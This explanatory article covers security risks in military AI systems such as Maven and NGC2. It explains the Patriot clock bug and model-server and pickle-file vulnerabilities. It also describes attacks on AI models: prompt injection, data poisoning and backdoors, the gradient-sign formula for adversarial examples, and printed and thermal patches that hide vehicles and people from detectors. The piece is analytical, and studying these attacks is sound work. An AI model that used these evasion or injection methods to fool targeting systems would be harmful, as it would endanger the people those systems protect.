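# Bugs, Exploitation and Security Risks in Military AI

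## Military AI systems and the ways they can fail

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that used to need a trained person, such as spotting a vehicle in drone footage, sorting intelligence reports or matching weapons to targets. Nearly all current systems rely on machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. These systems contain mistakes, as all software does, but they also fail in ways that older software doesn't, and in war an opponent has a strong reason to look for their weaknesses.

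The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) began Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone surveillance video. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Maven's image-recognition models learned from millions of labelled pictures and now draw yellow boxes around possible targets and blue ones around friendly forces and no-strike zones. The models could fail by drawing a yellow box around a bus or by not drawing one around a missile launcher.

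Those boxes now appear inside a much larger product, the Maven Smart System, which is command-and-control software that commanders use to follow a battle and direct their forces. The Army is building another such system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar, signals intelligence and other feeds, with more than 150 sources in Palantir's demonstrations. It can also propose which aircraft or munition to assign to each target. Palantir maintains that people still select and approve the targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

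According to two senior officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), the number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, and the system helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that an agreement of 1 October lets every Marine Corps command use Maven on any applicable network. The earlier licence covered only certain commands on one classified network. The officials' figures don't include a count of mistaken targets, so they don't show how often the software is wrong.

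Large language models, which learn from text and produce text in reply to a request, reached most of the Department's workforce through a website called GenAI.mil. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the Department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government, according to The Ritz Herald's *War Department Adds ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil Platform*. By then more than 1.7 million of the Department's 3 million or so personnel had used the site, ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports. The new tools can be used with sensitive information below the secret level, and are intended mostly for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Claude Gov, which the AI company Anthropic built for US national-security agencies, is used for more sensitive work. Maven has also used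 Anthropic's Claude, Newsmax notes, so a single platform can contain vision models, a language model and a great deal of conventional code.

A pilot normally steers a small strike drone by radio, but jamming can break the link just before the drone arrives. Some drones therefore carry a computer that can guide them without the link. The pilot marks a target in the camera picture, and a vision model on the computer tracks it and steers for the rest of the flight. Ukrainian forces fly drones with such computers, including Auterion's Skynode. Because the pilot picks the target, these drones are not fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention. But once the link is lost, nobody can correct the drone if its model switches from tracking a truck to tracking the house behind it.

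### Bugs, model failures and attacks

Training begins with a mathematical function that has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and with many examples, such as photographs in which people have labelled every tank. A training program feeds in the examples, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the right answer is at first the next piece of text. To run the model, engineers stop adjusting the parameters and load them onto a server or a drone, where the function turns each new image or question into an output.

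A *bug* is a mistake in ordinary program code or configuration, such as a wrong unit or a missing permission check. A *model failure* is a wrong or unwanted output from a trained model whose code runs as written. Nobody writes down the rule such a model uses to tell a tank from a lorry, so if it labels a school bus as a missile launcher, there may be no faulty line for an engineer to fix. She can retrain the model with more pictures of buses and test whether the error has gone, but this is less certain to work than correcting a line of code.

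A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could use to make a system do something its owner does not want. Many bugs, such as a misspelt menu, are not vulnerabilities. An *exploit* is the input or procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. In an accident, the circumstances that trigger a flaw arise by chance, whereas in an attack someone brings them about deliberately. The same flaw can be behind both, and an operator looking at a screen may be unable to tell which has occurred.

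### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. It wounded another 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. A nearby battery of Patriot air-defence missiles, stationed to protect the air base, did not fire. Investigators from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined the battery's program down to individual machine instructions for the GAO report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

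When a Patriot radar detects a possible missile, the computer predicts where the object will be when the radar next looks and examines only that patch of sky, called the "range gate". If the object appears there, the computer treats it as a real target. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time since the last detection. The system's clock stored time as a whole number of tenths of a second, so the program had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds.

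That multiplication was the source of the trouble. In binary, 0.1 has no finite form, just as one third has none in decimal, and the Patriot's registers (the small stores in which the processor does its arithmetic) held only 24 bits. The computer cut the number off. The stored value fell short of 0.1 by about one part in a million, or more exactly by a factor of 2⁻²⁰, which comes to 0.000000095 of a second for every tick of the clock. A hundred hours contain 3.6 million ticks, and 3.6 million such errors add up to 0.34 of a second. GAO tabulated the drift and the distance by which it moved the range gate off the target:

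| Hours of continuous running | Error in calculated time (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The last figure implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as Mach 5, or 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the shift about 575 metres. The discrepancy does not affect the explanation of the failure, because the Patriot lost its target after running for about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

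A few months later, Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* described a puzzle in this account, which is that the drift should have cancelled. Tracking a missile depends on the interval between two radar pulses, not on the absolute time. If the program shortens both readings by the same proportion ε, the interval becomes (t₂ − t₁)(1 − ε). Over ten seconds, the error is a hundred-thousandth of a second, which is far too small to matter, however long the battery has been running.

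The clock error did not cancel because of an incomplete software update, which Skeel identifies as the fatal bug. To cope with fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate routine for converting the clock time, but they did not insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places where the program needed the conversion. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate reading from an accurate one. The result, t₂ − t₁(1 − ε), equals the true interval plus εt₁, and that extra term grows with every hour since the last restart.

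The Army had some warning. The Patriot's designers had expected it to run for only a few hours in one place, against aircraft flying at up to Mach 2. US commanders in the Gulf did not attach data recorders to their batteries, for fear of causing a shutdown. Israeli commanders did, and on 11 February their recordings showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Patriot officials told GAO that the system loses a Scud at a shift of 50 percent. Since the shift is proportional to time, the safe limit was about 20 hours, but the Army did not work that out from the Israeli data. It assumed that crews would not run their batteries for so long. On 21 February it warned them about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Corrected software, released on 16 February, reached Dhahran on the 26th, one day after the attack. Until then, crews could have reset the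 clock to zero by switching the battery off and on again, which takes 60 to 90 seconds.

The software that failed was ordinary code with no trained model, and no enemy caused the failure. Iraq fired the Scud, but GAO found a rounding error and a late delivery, and no evidence that Iraq knew about either. The bug explains why the battery never engaged the missile, but the 28 soldiers might have died even without it. Skeel points out that there was already serious doubt about whether Patriots could reliably hit Scuds.

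If Iraq had known of the drift, the bug would have been a vulnerability it could exploit through timing alone, without access to the computer. Radar transmissions can be detected, so a listener within range could have estimated how long a battery had been running. Occasional launches might have made the crew too nervous to switch the system off, even for a minute. Iraq could then have held its main salvo until the battery had been running for more than twenty hours.

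An attacker who knows about a flaw can also make failure more likely. For example, a battery that restarted once a day would be unable to track a Scud during the last four hours of each cycle. Missiles arriving at random would fall in that window one time in six, but an enemy who knew the schedule could time every missile to arrive then. A failure rate measured in peacetime counts only accidents, so it may not hold against a deliberate attack. Knowing about the flaw also helps the defender, since a crew that knew the 20-hour limit could have removed the danger by restarting the system in time.

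### Attacks on the model itself

Trained models give an attacker further openings, because their behaviour depends on data that other people may be able to influence. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes four main classes of attack. An *evasion* attack alters the input to a trained model to change its output, as when stickers on a road sign cause a vision model to misclassify it. The altered input is called an *adversarial example*. A *poisoning* attack tampers with the training data (*data poisoning*) or the model's parameters, and it can plant a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A *privacy* attack extracts information about the training data or the model. A *misuse* attack gets round a developer's restrictions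 on the output of a generative model, which produces text or images.

The last of these classes fits military use imperfectly, because NIST treats the person who circumvents a restriction as the attacker, whereas a military customer may regard the supplier's restriction as the defect. In *prompt injection*, an attacker places text in material that a language model reads, and the model then follows that text as an instruction. This is possible because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. The technique spans several of NIST's classes, since an attacker can use it to corrupt an answer, leak a document or stall a service.

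How much an attacker can do also depends on their access to the model. With *white-box* access, the attacker has the model's internals and can calculate which small change to an input will do the most damage. With *black-box* access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and has to search by trial and error. NIST calls the cases in between *gray-box*. Black-box attacks are slower, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool an image classifier. An attacker can also train a substitute model, build a white-box attack against it, and try that attack on the real target. This often works because different models tend to learn similar boundaries between categories.

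Secrecy protects some military models much better than others. An enemy will struggle to send a thousand test images to a model on a classified network. But a guided drone may come down in enemy territory with its model's parameters still on board, and unless the maker has protected them well, the enemy can read them and use white-box attacks instead of black-box ones.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues excludes design flaws that cause failures with no attacker present, so it would not cover the failure at Dhahran. It also leaves attacks on the platform that a model runs on to conventional cybersecurity. For a trained model, that platform is the *inference stack*, which consists of the servers, libraries, drivers and interfaces that run the model and connect it to users and tools. Maven's links to its 150 or more sources and its controls over who may open an account are part of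 this conventional code, and a bug there can put the wrong target on a commander's screen even when every model works correctly.

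## Bugs in the software that surrounds the model

A user's question passes through ordinary software on its way to the model, and so does the answer on its way back. Suppose a staff officer asks a military chatbot which bridges on a route can carry a 60-tonne tank. She logs in and types her question on a web page, which passes it to a *model server*, a program that holds the model in memory and runs it for many users at once. The server depends on libraries (packages of ready-made code) and on drivers, which let it use the graphics processors that do the arithmetic. To find the answer, the chatbot searches a data store of engineering reports, and it may then use a connected tool to draw the route on a shared map. A bug at any of these steps can help an attacker, but what the attacker gains varies widely.

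### The path of a request

The login establishes who an officer is, and a separate check must establish what she may see. If the login works but that check is missing, an attacker who steals her password can read everyone's files, not just hers. The web page may also treat text that a user typed as code. An attacker can then plant a message that runs as a program in another user's browser, act under that user's name, and read their past questions. In a headquarters, those questions come close to a list of what the staff is planning.

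The model server is a more valuable target because every user's requests pass through it. An attacker who can run code there can read all the requests, alter the model's answers, or copy its parameters to gain white-box access for later attacks. Researchers and software makers publish such flaws under numbers from a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and usually rate their severity from 0 to 10.

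In April 2025 the maintainers of vLLM, an open-source model server, disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-32444, and rated its severity 10 out of 10. vLLM can divide its work among several machines, and an optional add-on called Mooncake passes half-finished work between them. The receiving code accepted connections from any machine that could reach it and unpacked the incoming data with a method that can run commands hidden in it. Anyone on the same network could therefore take over the server without a password. Version 0.8.5 fixed the flaw. Installations without Mooncake were never exposed, so an operator can't judge from the severity score alone whether her own server is at risk.

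In August 2025, the cloud-security company Wiz published details of a subtler case in Nvidia's Triton Inference Server. One error message revealed the name of a private area of the server's memory. Another feature, which lets users share memory with the server, did not check whether a requested area was private. Someone who combined the two could read and write the server's private memory and then run commands on the machine. Nvidia rated the most serious of the three flaws, CVE-2025-23319, at 8.1 out of 10 and fixed all three in version 25.07.

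The Government Accountability Office (GAO) calls this technique *vulnerability chaining*. Its *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a review of US weapons then under development, defines the term as combining several flaws, each perhaps minor alone, into a more serious attack. A busy team might put off fixing a flaw like a name leaked in an error message. Both vLLM and Triton are general-purpose products, and neither notice concerns a military installation. But GAO notes that many weapon systems rely on commercial and open-source software, and they inherit its vulnerabilities.

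Problems at the data store often come from the server's own account. The server may have permission to open every document and rely on a few lines of code to filter the results for each user. If that filter is missing, a clerk who isn't authorised to open a secret file can ask the model to summarise it. An attacker who can write to the store can do more damage by changing a single entry, such as a bridge's load limit, so that the model gives a wrong answer even though it is working correctly.

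An attacker who exploits a bug in a tool connected to the model can do whatever the tool has permission to do. They can mislead people through a tool that only draws on a map, but they can do much more harm through one that passes orders to an artillery battery. An attacker can also misuse a tool that has no bugs by putting hostile text in a document the model reads, which is called prompt injection. Unless the system logs each step, nobody can reconstruct afterwards what the attacker read or changed.

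### Model files that run code

Many model files can run code when they are loaded, even though a model's parameters are only numbers. Engineers often save models in *pickle*, a storage format that comes with Python, the main programming language of machine learning. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding whatever the engineer saved, and those instructions can name functions for Python to call. Normally they rebuild tables of numbers, but an attacker can add an instruction that starts the attacker's own program.

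The hidden program runs as soon as the file opens, before anyone uses the model, and it has all the permissions of the engineer or server that opened the file. The rest of the file then loads as usual and the model behaves normally, so testing the model's answers will not reveal that the program ran.

PyTorch, one of the most widely used machine-learning libraries, has a setting that is meant to reject everything in a file except the parameters. In April 2025 PyTorch's maintainers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a bug that let a specially made file run commands even when users had turned this setting on, as recommended. They rated it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Version 2.6.0 fixed the bug.

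A stronger remedy is to use a format that contains no instructions. Safetensors, developed by the AI company Hugging Face, stores only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so there is nothing to execute. It does not protect against a backdoor trained into the numbers. A military that accepts a pickle file from a subcontractor is installing a program and needs to check it as it would any other.

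### The Army's memo on NGC2

Several of these bugs appeared together in Next Generation Command and Control, the Army system mentioned earlier. It replaces separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with one pool of data. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, won a $100 million contract in 2025 to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms, and said it had one working in a field test eight weeks later.

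On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed an internal memo about that prototype. He was also the prototype's authorising official, the person who judges whether a system's security risk is acceptable. Breaking Defense obtained the memo first, and Reuters saw it later. According to the Reuters report, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025), Chiulli wrote, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". He added that the Army could not verify that the software was secure.

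Each complaint had a specific basis. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need. The system kept no log of what users did with classified information. It also hosted other companies' applications that the Army had never assessed for security. One of these had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 possible flaws that still needed assessment. Some of those 600 or more items may have turned out to be harmless, so the larger counts are less informative than the count of 25.

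The gaps were more dangerous in combination. An enemy could get in through an unassessed application and reach everything else because the permission check was missing, and without logs the Army might never notice. Chiulli concluded that the likelihood of an adversary gaining "persistent undetectable access" made the system a "very high risk". Pomerleau's Breaking Defense report, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, quotes him also blaming "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

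Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir's spokesperson said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters on 3 October that the Army had fixed many of the issues within days or weeks. He thought only one application still had some vulnerabilities.

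Nobody who replied denied that the findings were accurate on 5 September. Anduril disputed only whether they were still true. Palantir answered for its own product, but much of the memo concerned other companies' applications and how the whole system controlled access. Garciga said that a security review is meant to find such flaws early, which is a fair point about a prototype, but soldiers were already using this one with live artillery. Anduril publicised an exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, in which they fired 26 howitzer missions.

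Army officials also said the repairs had allowed an exercise called Ivy Sting to go ahead without delay on 15 September, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*. In the ten days between the memo and the exercise, a team might well have switched on logging or added a permission check, but it could hardly have examined several hundred reported flaws in other companies' code. That may be why Garciga still knew of an unfinished application in October.

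### NGC2 in 2026

The Army kept both the system and its main suppliers. In June 2026 it put Anduril in charge of a common data layer, the software that every application will use to share information. Palantir and a smaller company, Raft, are partners. U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) describes a May exercise in which the 4th Infantry Division worked through cyber and electronic attacks modelled on real threats. The exercise involved more than 2,500 devices and 40 applications, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). Neither account gives the number of attacks that succeeded.

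About 10,000 soldiers then took the system into the Mojave Desert for ten days in July. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* contains the fullest public description so far of the system's defences, given by officials there. Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's command-and-control programmes, said that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system. The Army had turned away vendors that could not meet its security requirements. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically cut it off while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

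If these descriptions are right, they resolve the memo's concern about unassessed applications but only part of its concern about visibility, because software can detect a misbehaving application without recording which soldier opened which file. When the officials discussed access control with Axios, they talked mainly about convenience. An earlier version had made troops type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, and vendors redesigned it so that soldiers log in once while further controls run in the background. All of this evidence comes from officials who want the programme to succeed, and the Army has not published a test of whether the controls now keep users away from data they have no need to see, which was Chiulli's concern.

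The desert test also exposed more mundane faults. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) reports that hardware overheated and connections dropped fairly often. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Axios found that others kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. Whiteboard maps are slow, but they would still be usable after a cyberattack.

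The Army announced on 29 July that the system was "ready to scale" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). In September III Armored Corps in Texas began to receive the communications links and computers, but not yet the data layer or the applications (Lawrence, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026). I Corps, which covers the Pacific, is to get everything, starting with software in October. A contract of 30 September pays Anduril $162.8 million for the first stage of that work and could grow to $1.8 billion over five years. The I Corps commander told reporters on 13 October that the pace would depend on funds, which Congress had not yet approved (Ceder, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, 2026).

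### An old problem with new parts

The Department's testers had been finding flaws like those Chiulli described for years. GAO's 2018 review found that nearly every major weapon programme they tested between 2012 and 2017 had flaws that an enemy could have used to wreck a mission. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team could watch the operators' screens in real time and manipulate the system. A third displayed a message on users' terminals telling them to insert two quarters to continue. The testers mostly used simple tools and were helped by basic lapses such as poor password management and unencrypted communications.

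Until about 2014, many people in the Department did not think cybersecurity applied to weapons. Its main policy on requirements did not tell programmes to treat resistance to cyberattack as a key measure of performance, and some programme offices tried to avoid security tests, arguing that they had no security requirements to meet. Officials also dismissed some bad test results as unrealistic. A later GAO audit found that cybersecurity requirements were also missing or unclear in contracts, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress*.

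The 2018 findings could overstate or understate the number of flaws in the weapons soldiers received. The systems tested were still in development, so engineers may have fixed some flaws before delivery. But the tests were short and limited, some programmes had never had one, and GAO judged that the known flaws were probably a small fraction of the total.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Department's most expensive weapon programmes. It reports that fewer major programmes carried out key cybersecurity assessments before the relevant milestones than a year earlier. Among programmes on a fast-track route for rapid prototyping and fielding, only 4 of 19 had done the recommended assessments on time or planned to, compared with 3 of 12 the year before. Most programmes also had no strategy for *zero trust*, the principle that a system should verify every attempt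 to gain access, even from inside its own network. NGC2's missing permission checks violated this principle.

These are counts of assessments, not flaws, so they don't show whether American weapons are more or less secure than in 2018. GAO was also applying guidance from 2020, which the Department has since replaced, and NGC2 is not among the programmes it assesses individually. The figures do show that many programmes still look for vulnerabilities late, when repairs cost more. Staff cuts since May 2025 have also limited the oversight that the Department's operational test office can provide, according to a separate GAO report described in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

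None of the weaknesses in the 2018 review depended on AI. AI platforms also bring in more suppliers. NGC2 combines over 40 applications from more than 60 companies, and the Army intends to keep adding and dropping vendors. A security review of one version may therefore not hold for the next.

The suppliers also use many of the same parts. Two rival companies may sell the Army different applications that both open their model files with PyTorch, so a single flaw in PyTorch would affect both. Buying from several firms therefore gives less protection than it appears to. A flaw in the Army's common data layer would similarly reach every unit that uses it.

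The Army has good reason to combine artillery, logistics and airspace data, because both models and planners do better with more data. The old separate systems were slow and frustrating, but an intruder who got into the logistics system did not automatically learn where the guns were. In the 2025 prototype, one stolen account would have given an intruder access to all of this data.

Shared software also has advantages. Engineers can fix a shared library once for everybody, and a single platform gives defenders one place for permission checks and monitoring, instead of dozens of ageing systems that each need separate care. Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, reports Anduril's argument that a common layer lets the Army add new systems without rebuilding what lies beneath them. But these advantages depend on somebody building the checks, which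 nobody had done as of September 2025.

### Networks cut off from the internet

Isolated networks give military systems only partial protection from these problems, although a common argument is that they prevent most of them. Several programme officials told GAO in 2018 that weapon systems were more secure than other systems, and noted that they typically had no direct connection to the internet. Isolation would have shielded a server with the vLLM flaw from everyone except people and programs already on its network, because no outside machine could have sent it a request. Isolation also makes stolen data harder to get out.

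A system without a direct internet connection may still have an indirect one. GAO pointed out that some weapons connect to other systems, such as electrical ones, that connect to the public internet. Radio and radar receivers also take in signals from outside. The review's civilian example is the 2013 attack on the American retailer Target, in which hackers first got in through a refrigeration and heating contractor. Target's payment system had no direct link to the internet, but it shared a network with a system the hackers could reach, and they obtained data on 41 million customers.

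People also carry malware across the gap. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the malware spread undetected through both classified and unclassified systems of US Central Command. William Lynn, then the deputy secretary of defense, disclosed this in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010. An attacker needs a route back out to steal secrets this way, but not to delete maps or change bridge limits.

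Operators of an isolated network can do without flash drives more easily than they can do without updates. They have to bring in every new model and library repair from outside, and a malicious model file could arrive in the same approved delivery. If they respond by allowing fewer deliveries, known flaws stay unpatched for longer. Officials of one programme told GAO that they were meant to install security patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Some weapons could receive patches only when they returned to particular locations. Attackers can read about a flaw the day it is published, and AI tools that find bugs may shorten the time they need to exploit it.

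The Army has chosen to update NGC2 frequently. Stone reports that in October 2025 Garciga expected the Palantir cloud service that NGC2 runs on to receive a "continuous authority to operate". An ordinary authority to operate is an official's decision that a system's security risk is acceptable, and the continuous kind lets the Army deploy software updates more quickly. This speeds up repairs, but it would also speed up the delivery of a tampered update that got past the automatic scans.

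Isolation protects least against insiders. In one of the tests GAO reviewed, a weapon system adequately kept out remote users but failed to stop insiders. An enemy could also gain inside access by capturing equipment, because NGC2 extends to tablets that soldiers carry into battle. If a captured tablet is still logged in, the enemy can see whatever its owner was allowed to see until somebody notices and shuts off the account. The September 2025 prototype let every user see everything and had no log that could have revealed the enemy's activity.

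## Deceiving systems that recognise targets and objects

A targeting model can fail even if its code has no bugs and its network is secure, because the enemy controls part of what its camera records. The enemy can paint a vehicle, cover it with a printed pattern, build a plywood copy of it, or park it somewhere unusual. Some of these tricks exploit the mathematics of trained models, while others were in use before computers existed.

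### Why small changes can flip an answer

An image classifier receives a picture as a long list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the picture "tank" if the total is above zero. Changing one pixel slightly barely affects the total. But an attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel slightly, darkening those with positive weights and brightening those with negative ones, so that all the small changes lower the total.

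Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this idea into a formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original picture and x′ the altered one. L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces by adjusting the model's parameters. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises as each input value increases, and "sign" keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. The number ε limits how much each input value can change. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and alters the picture to increase the loss.

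For a linear classifier with n inputs and weights of average size m, the attack moves the score by ε·m·n. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, has 10,000 inputs. If the average weight size is 0.01 and ε is 0.02, the score moves by 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2.0. Each pixel changes by about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, which a person would hardly notice. This change can turn a score of +1.0 into −1.0, which under the usual conversion to probabilities lowers the model's confidence in "tank" from 73% to 27%.

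Random noise of the same strength does far less because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. If every weight in this example has size 0.01, random changes of 0.02 typically move the score by only 0.02, a hundredth of the deliberate shift. A model can therefore pass every test on grainy images and still be easy to attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the formula on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With an ε of 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A change of that size is quite visible, though people can still read the digits. An imperceptible change was enough to make GoogLeNet, a large neural network, misclassify a photograph.

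Neural networks are not linear, so it is less obvious why the formula works on them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks behave almost linearly because engineers design them that way to make training easier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests this directly. A common type of network consists of many linear pieces joined together, and the researchers calculated exactly where one piece ends and the next begins. The original and altered pictures lay on different pieces, and there were more joins in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, which is the opposite of what the linear explanation predicts.

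That result weakens the explanation but does not refute it. According to *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022), approximate linearity fits the observations that adversarial examples are common and that simple methods find them. A rival account, based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, explains only the first. The dispute matters more to defenders, who want to remove the cause, than to attackers, who can use the formula whichever account is right.

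### From pixels to printed patches

The formula assumes that the attacker can set every pixel. *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) gives the example of an adversary who modifies drone imagery to disguise a mobile missile launcher. To do that, the adversary must first break into the drone's data link or the network behind it. An attacker without that access can change only the scene, and the changes must still fool the system after printing, in sunlight, at a distance and from an unpredictable camera angle. Physical attacks therefore make large changes to a small area, usually with a printed sheet that researchers call an *adversarial patch*.

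These attacks are usually aimed at an *object detector*, a model that finds objects in a wide picture and draws boxes around them, as Maven's models do. Many detectors give each possible box an objectness score, which is the model's confidence that the box contains an object, and the software discards boxes that score below some threshold. A patch can therefore hide a truck by pushing the score below the threshold, without making the truck resemble something else.

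Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, designed patches to hide cars from a detector called YOLOv3, with white-box access. They pasted a patch into aerial photographs at random sizes, angles and brightness levels, and repeatedly adjusted its colours to reduce this sum:

highest objectness score + 0.01 × (penalty for unprintable colours) + 2.5 × (penalty for abrupt colour changes)

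The last term makes the patch smoother, and its weight strongly affects how well the attack works. For a patch laid around the car, objectness fell by 33% without the smoothing term and by 81% with a weight of 1.0. At a weight of 40, the patch was almost a single colour and objectness fell by only 47%.

In edited photographs, an optimised patch on the roof cut the detector's mean average precision, a score that penalises both missed objects and false alarms, from 56% to 6%. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 20%, so most of the drop came from covering the roof rather than from optimising the patch.

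Woo and Lee cite measurements on real cars from an earlier work. The roof patch was a sheet of paper about 1.2 metres by 0.8. From a height of 40 metres, it reduced the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of the level without a patch. From a drone at 60 metres, the figure ranged from 21% to 75%. Strips laid around the car worked best in edited photographs, but on a real street they left 43% of the original confidence in one case and 75% in another. Small errors in placing the strips spoil their effect, and unlike a roof patch, they don't move with the car. These averages don't show the share of frames in which the car went undetected.

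Painting the whole vehicle would avoid the problem of a patch that the camera can't see. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes the first vehicle camouflage of this kind, whose designers trained a second network to predict how a detector would score a simulated car in a given pattern, then used it to find the pattern with the lowest score. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) reports a later simulation of a car in grass-like camouflage. The detectors' average precision fell from 0.37 to 0.16 at an altitude of 30 metres and from 0.35 to 0.05 at 24 metres. The detectors did poorly from above even without the camouflage, so a fielded system trained on overhead pictures might be harder to fool.

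### Patches against thermal cameras

A thermal camera records heat radiation, so a pattern in ordinary ink largely disappears. An attacker has to change either a surface's temperature or its *emissivity*, which is how strongly it radiates at a given temperature. In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) optimised a pattern of aluminium foil strips and insulating tape, mainly against the detector YOLOv5, and fixed it to a person's upper body. The foil has low emissivity and looks cold to the camera. Most of the team work at China's National University of Defense Technology.

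Without the patch, the detector found people 98.7% of the time at distances of 2 to 8 metres. With the patch, the attack succeeded 94% of the time indoors, from 98% at 2 metres down to 90% at 8 metres. If success means that the detector missed a person it would otherwise have found, the patch cut the detection rate from about 99% to about 5%.

Outdoors the background mattered. The team made one general pattern, one for vegetation and one for city streets, and measured how often each succeeded:

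| Foil pattern | Indoors | Field | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94% | 82% | 53% |
| Designed for fields | 93% | 91% | 31% |
| Designed for cities | 94% | 69% | 80% |

A soldier who walked from a wood into a town would lose most of the field pattern's protection. Chen and colleagues therefore built a panel of 24 cells whose emissivity changes with a small voltage, so that the wearer can switch patterns. When it showed the right pattern, the panel succeeded 82% of the time in the field and 56% in the city. Both figures are well below the 91.55% that the abstract gives for switchable patches. The team also report no success rates for their tests beyond 15 metres, and a drone's thermal camera often works from much further away.

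### Distance, weather and a second sensor

An attack pattern works only if the camera can resolve it. A board 1.2 metres square covers 40 by 40 pixels if each pixel spans 3 centimetres of ground. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, it covers only 4 by 4, and the colours blend together. A low viewing angle also reduces detail, because a patch lying flat on a roof looks narrower as the camera moves towards the horizon. A soldier on the ground can't see it at all.

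Bad weather can hinder both a detector and an attacker trying to deceive it. When Woo and Lee added artificial fog, rain and snow to their test photographs, precision on unpatched cars fell from 56% to 34%. They concluded that designing patches for such weather doesn't help the attacker, because those patches generally reduced objectness (the detector's confidence that an object is present) by less. But the weather-trained patches reduced precision more in all six comparisons. The conclusion therefore depends on which measure is used, and precision is closer to what a military user cares about.

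In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) placed printed patches in desert scenes and found them "entirely ineffective" against detectors trained on aerial and satellite images. The successful tests over streets and car parks show that such attacks are possible, but not that a given patch would work over a battlefield.

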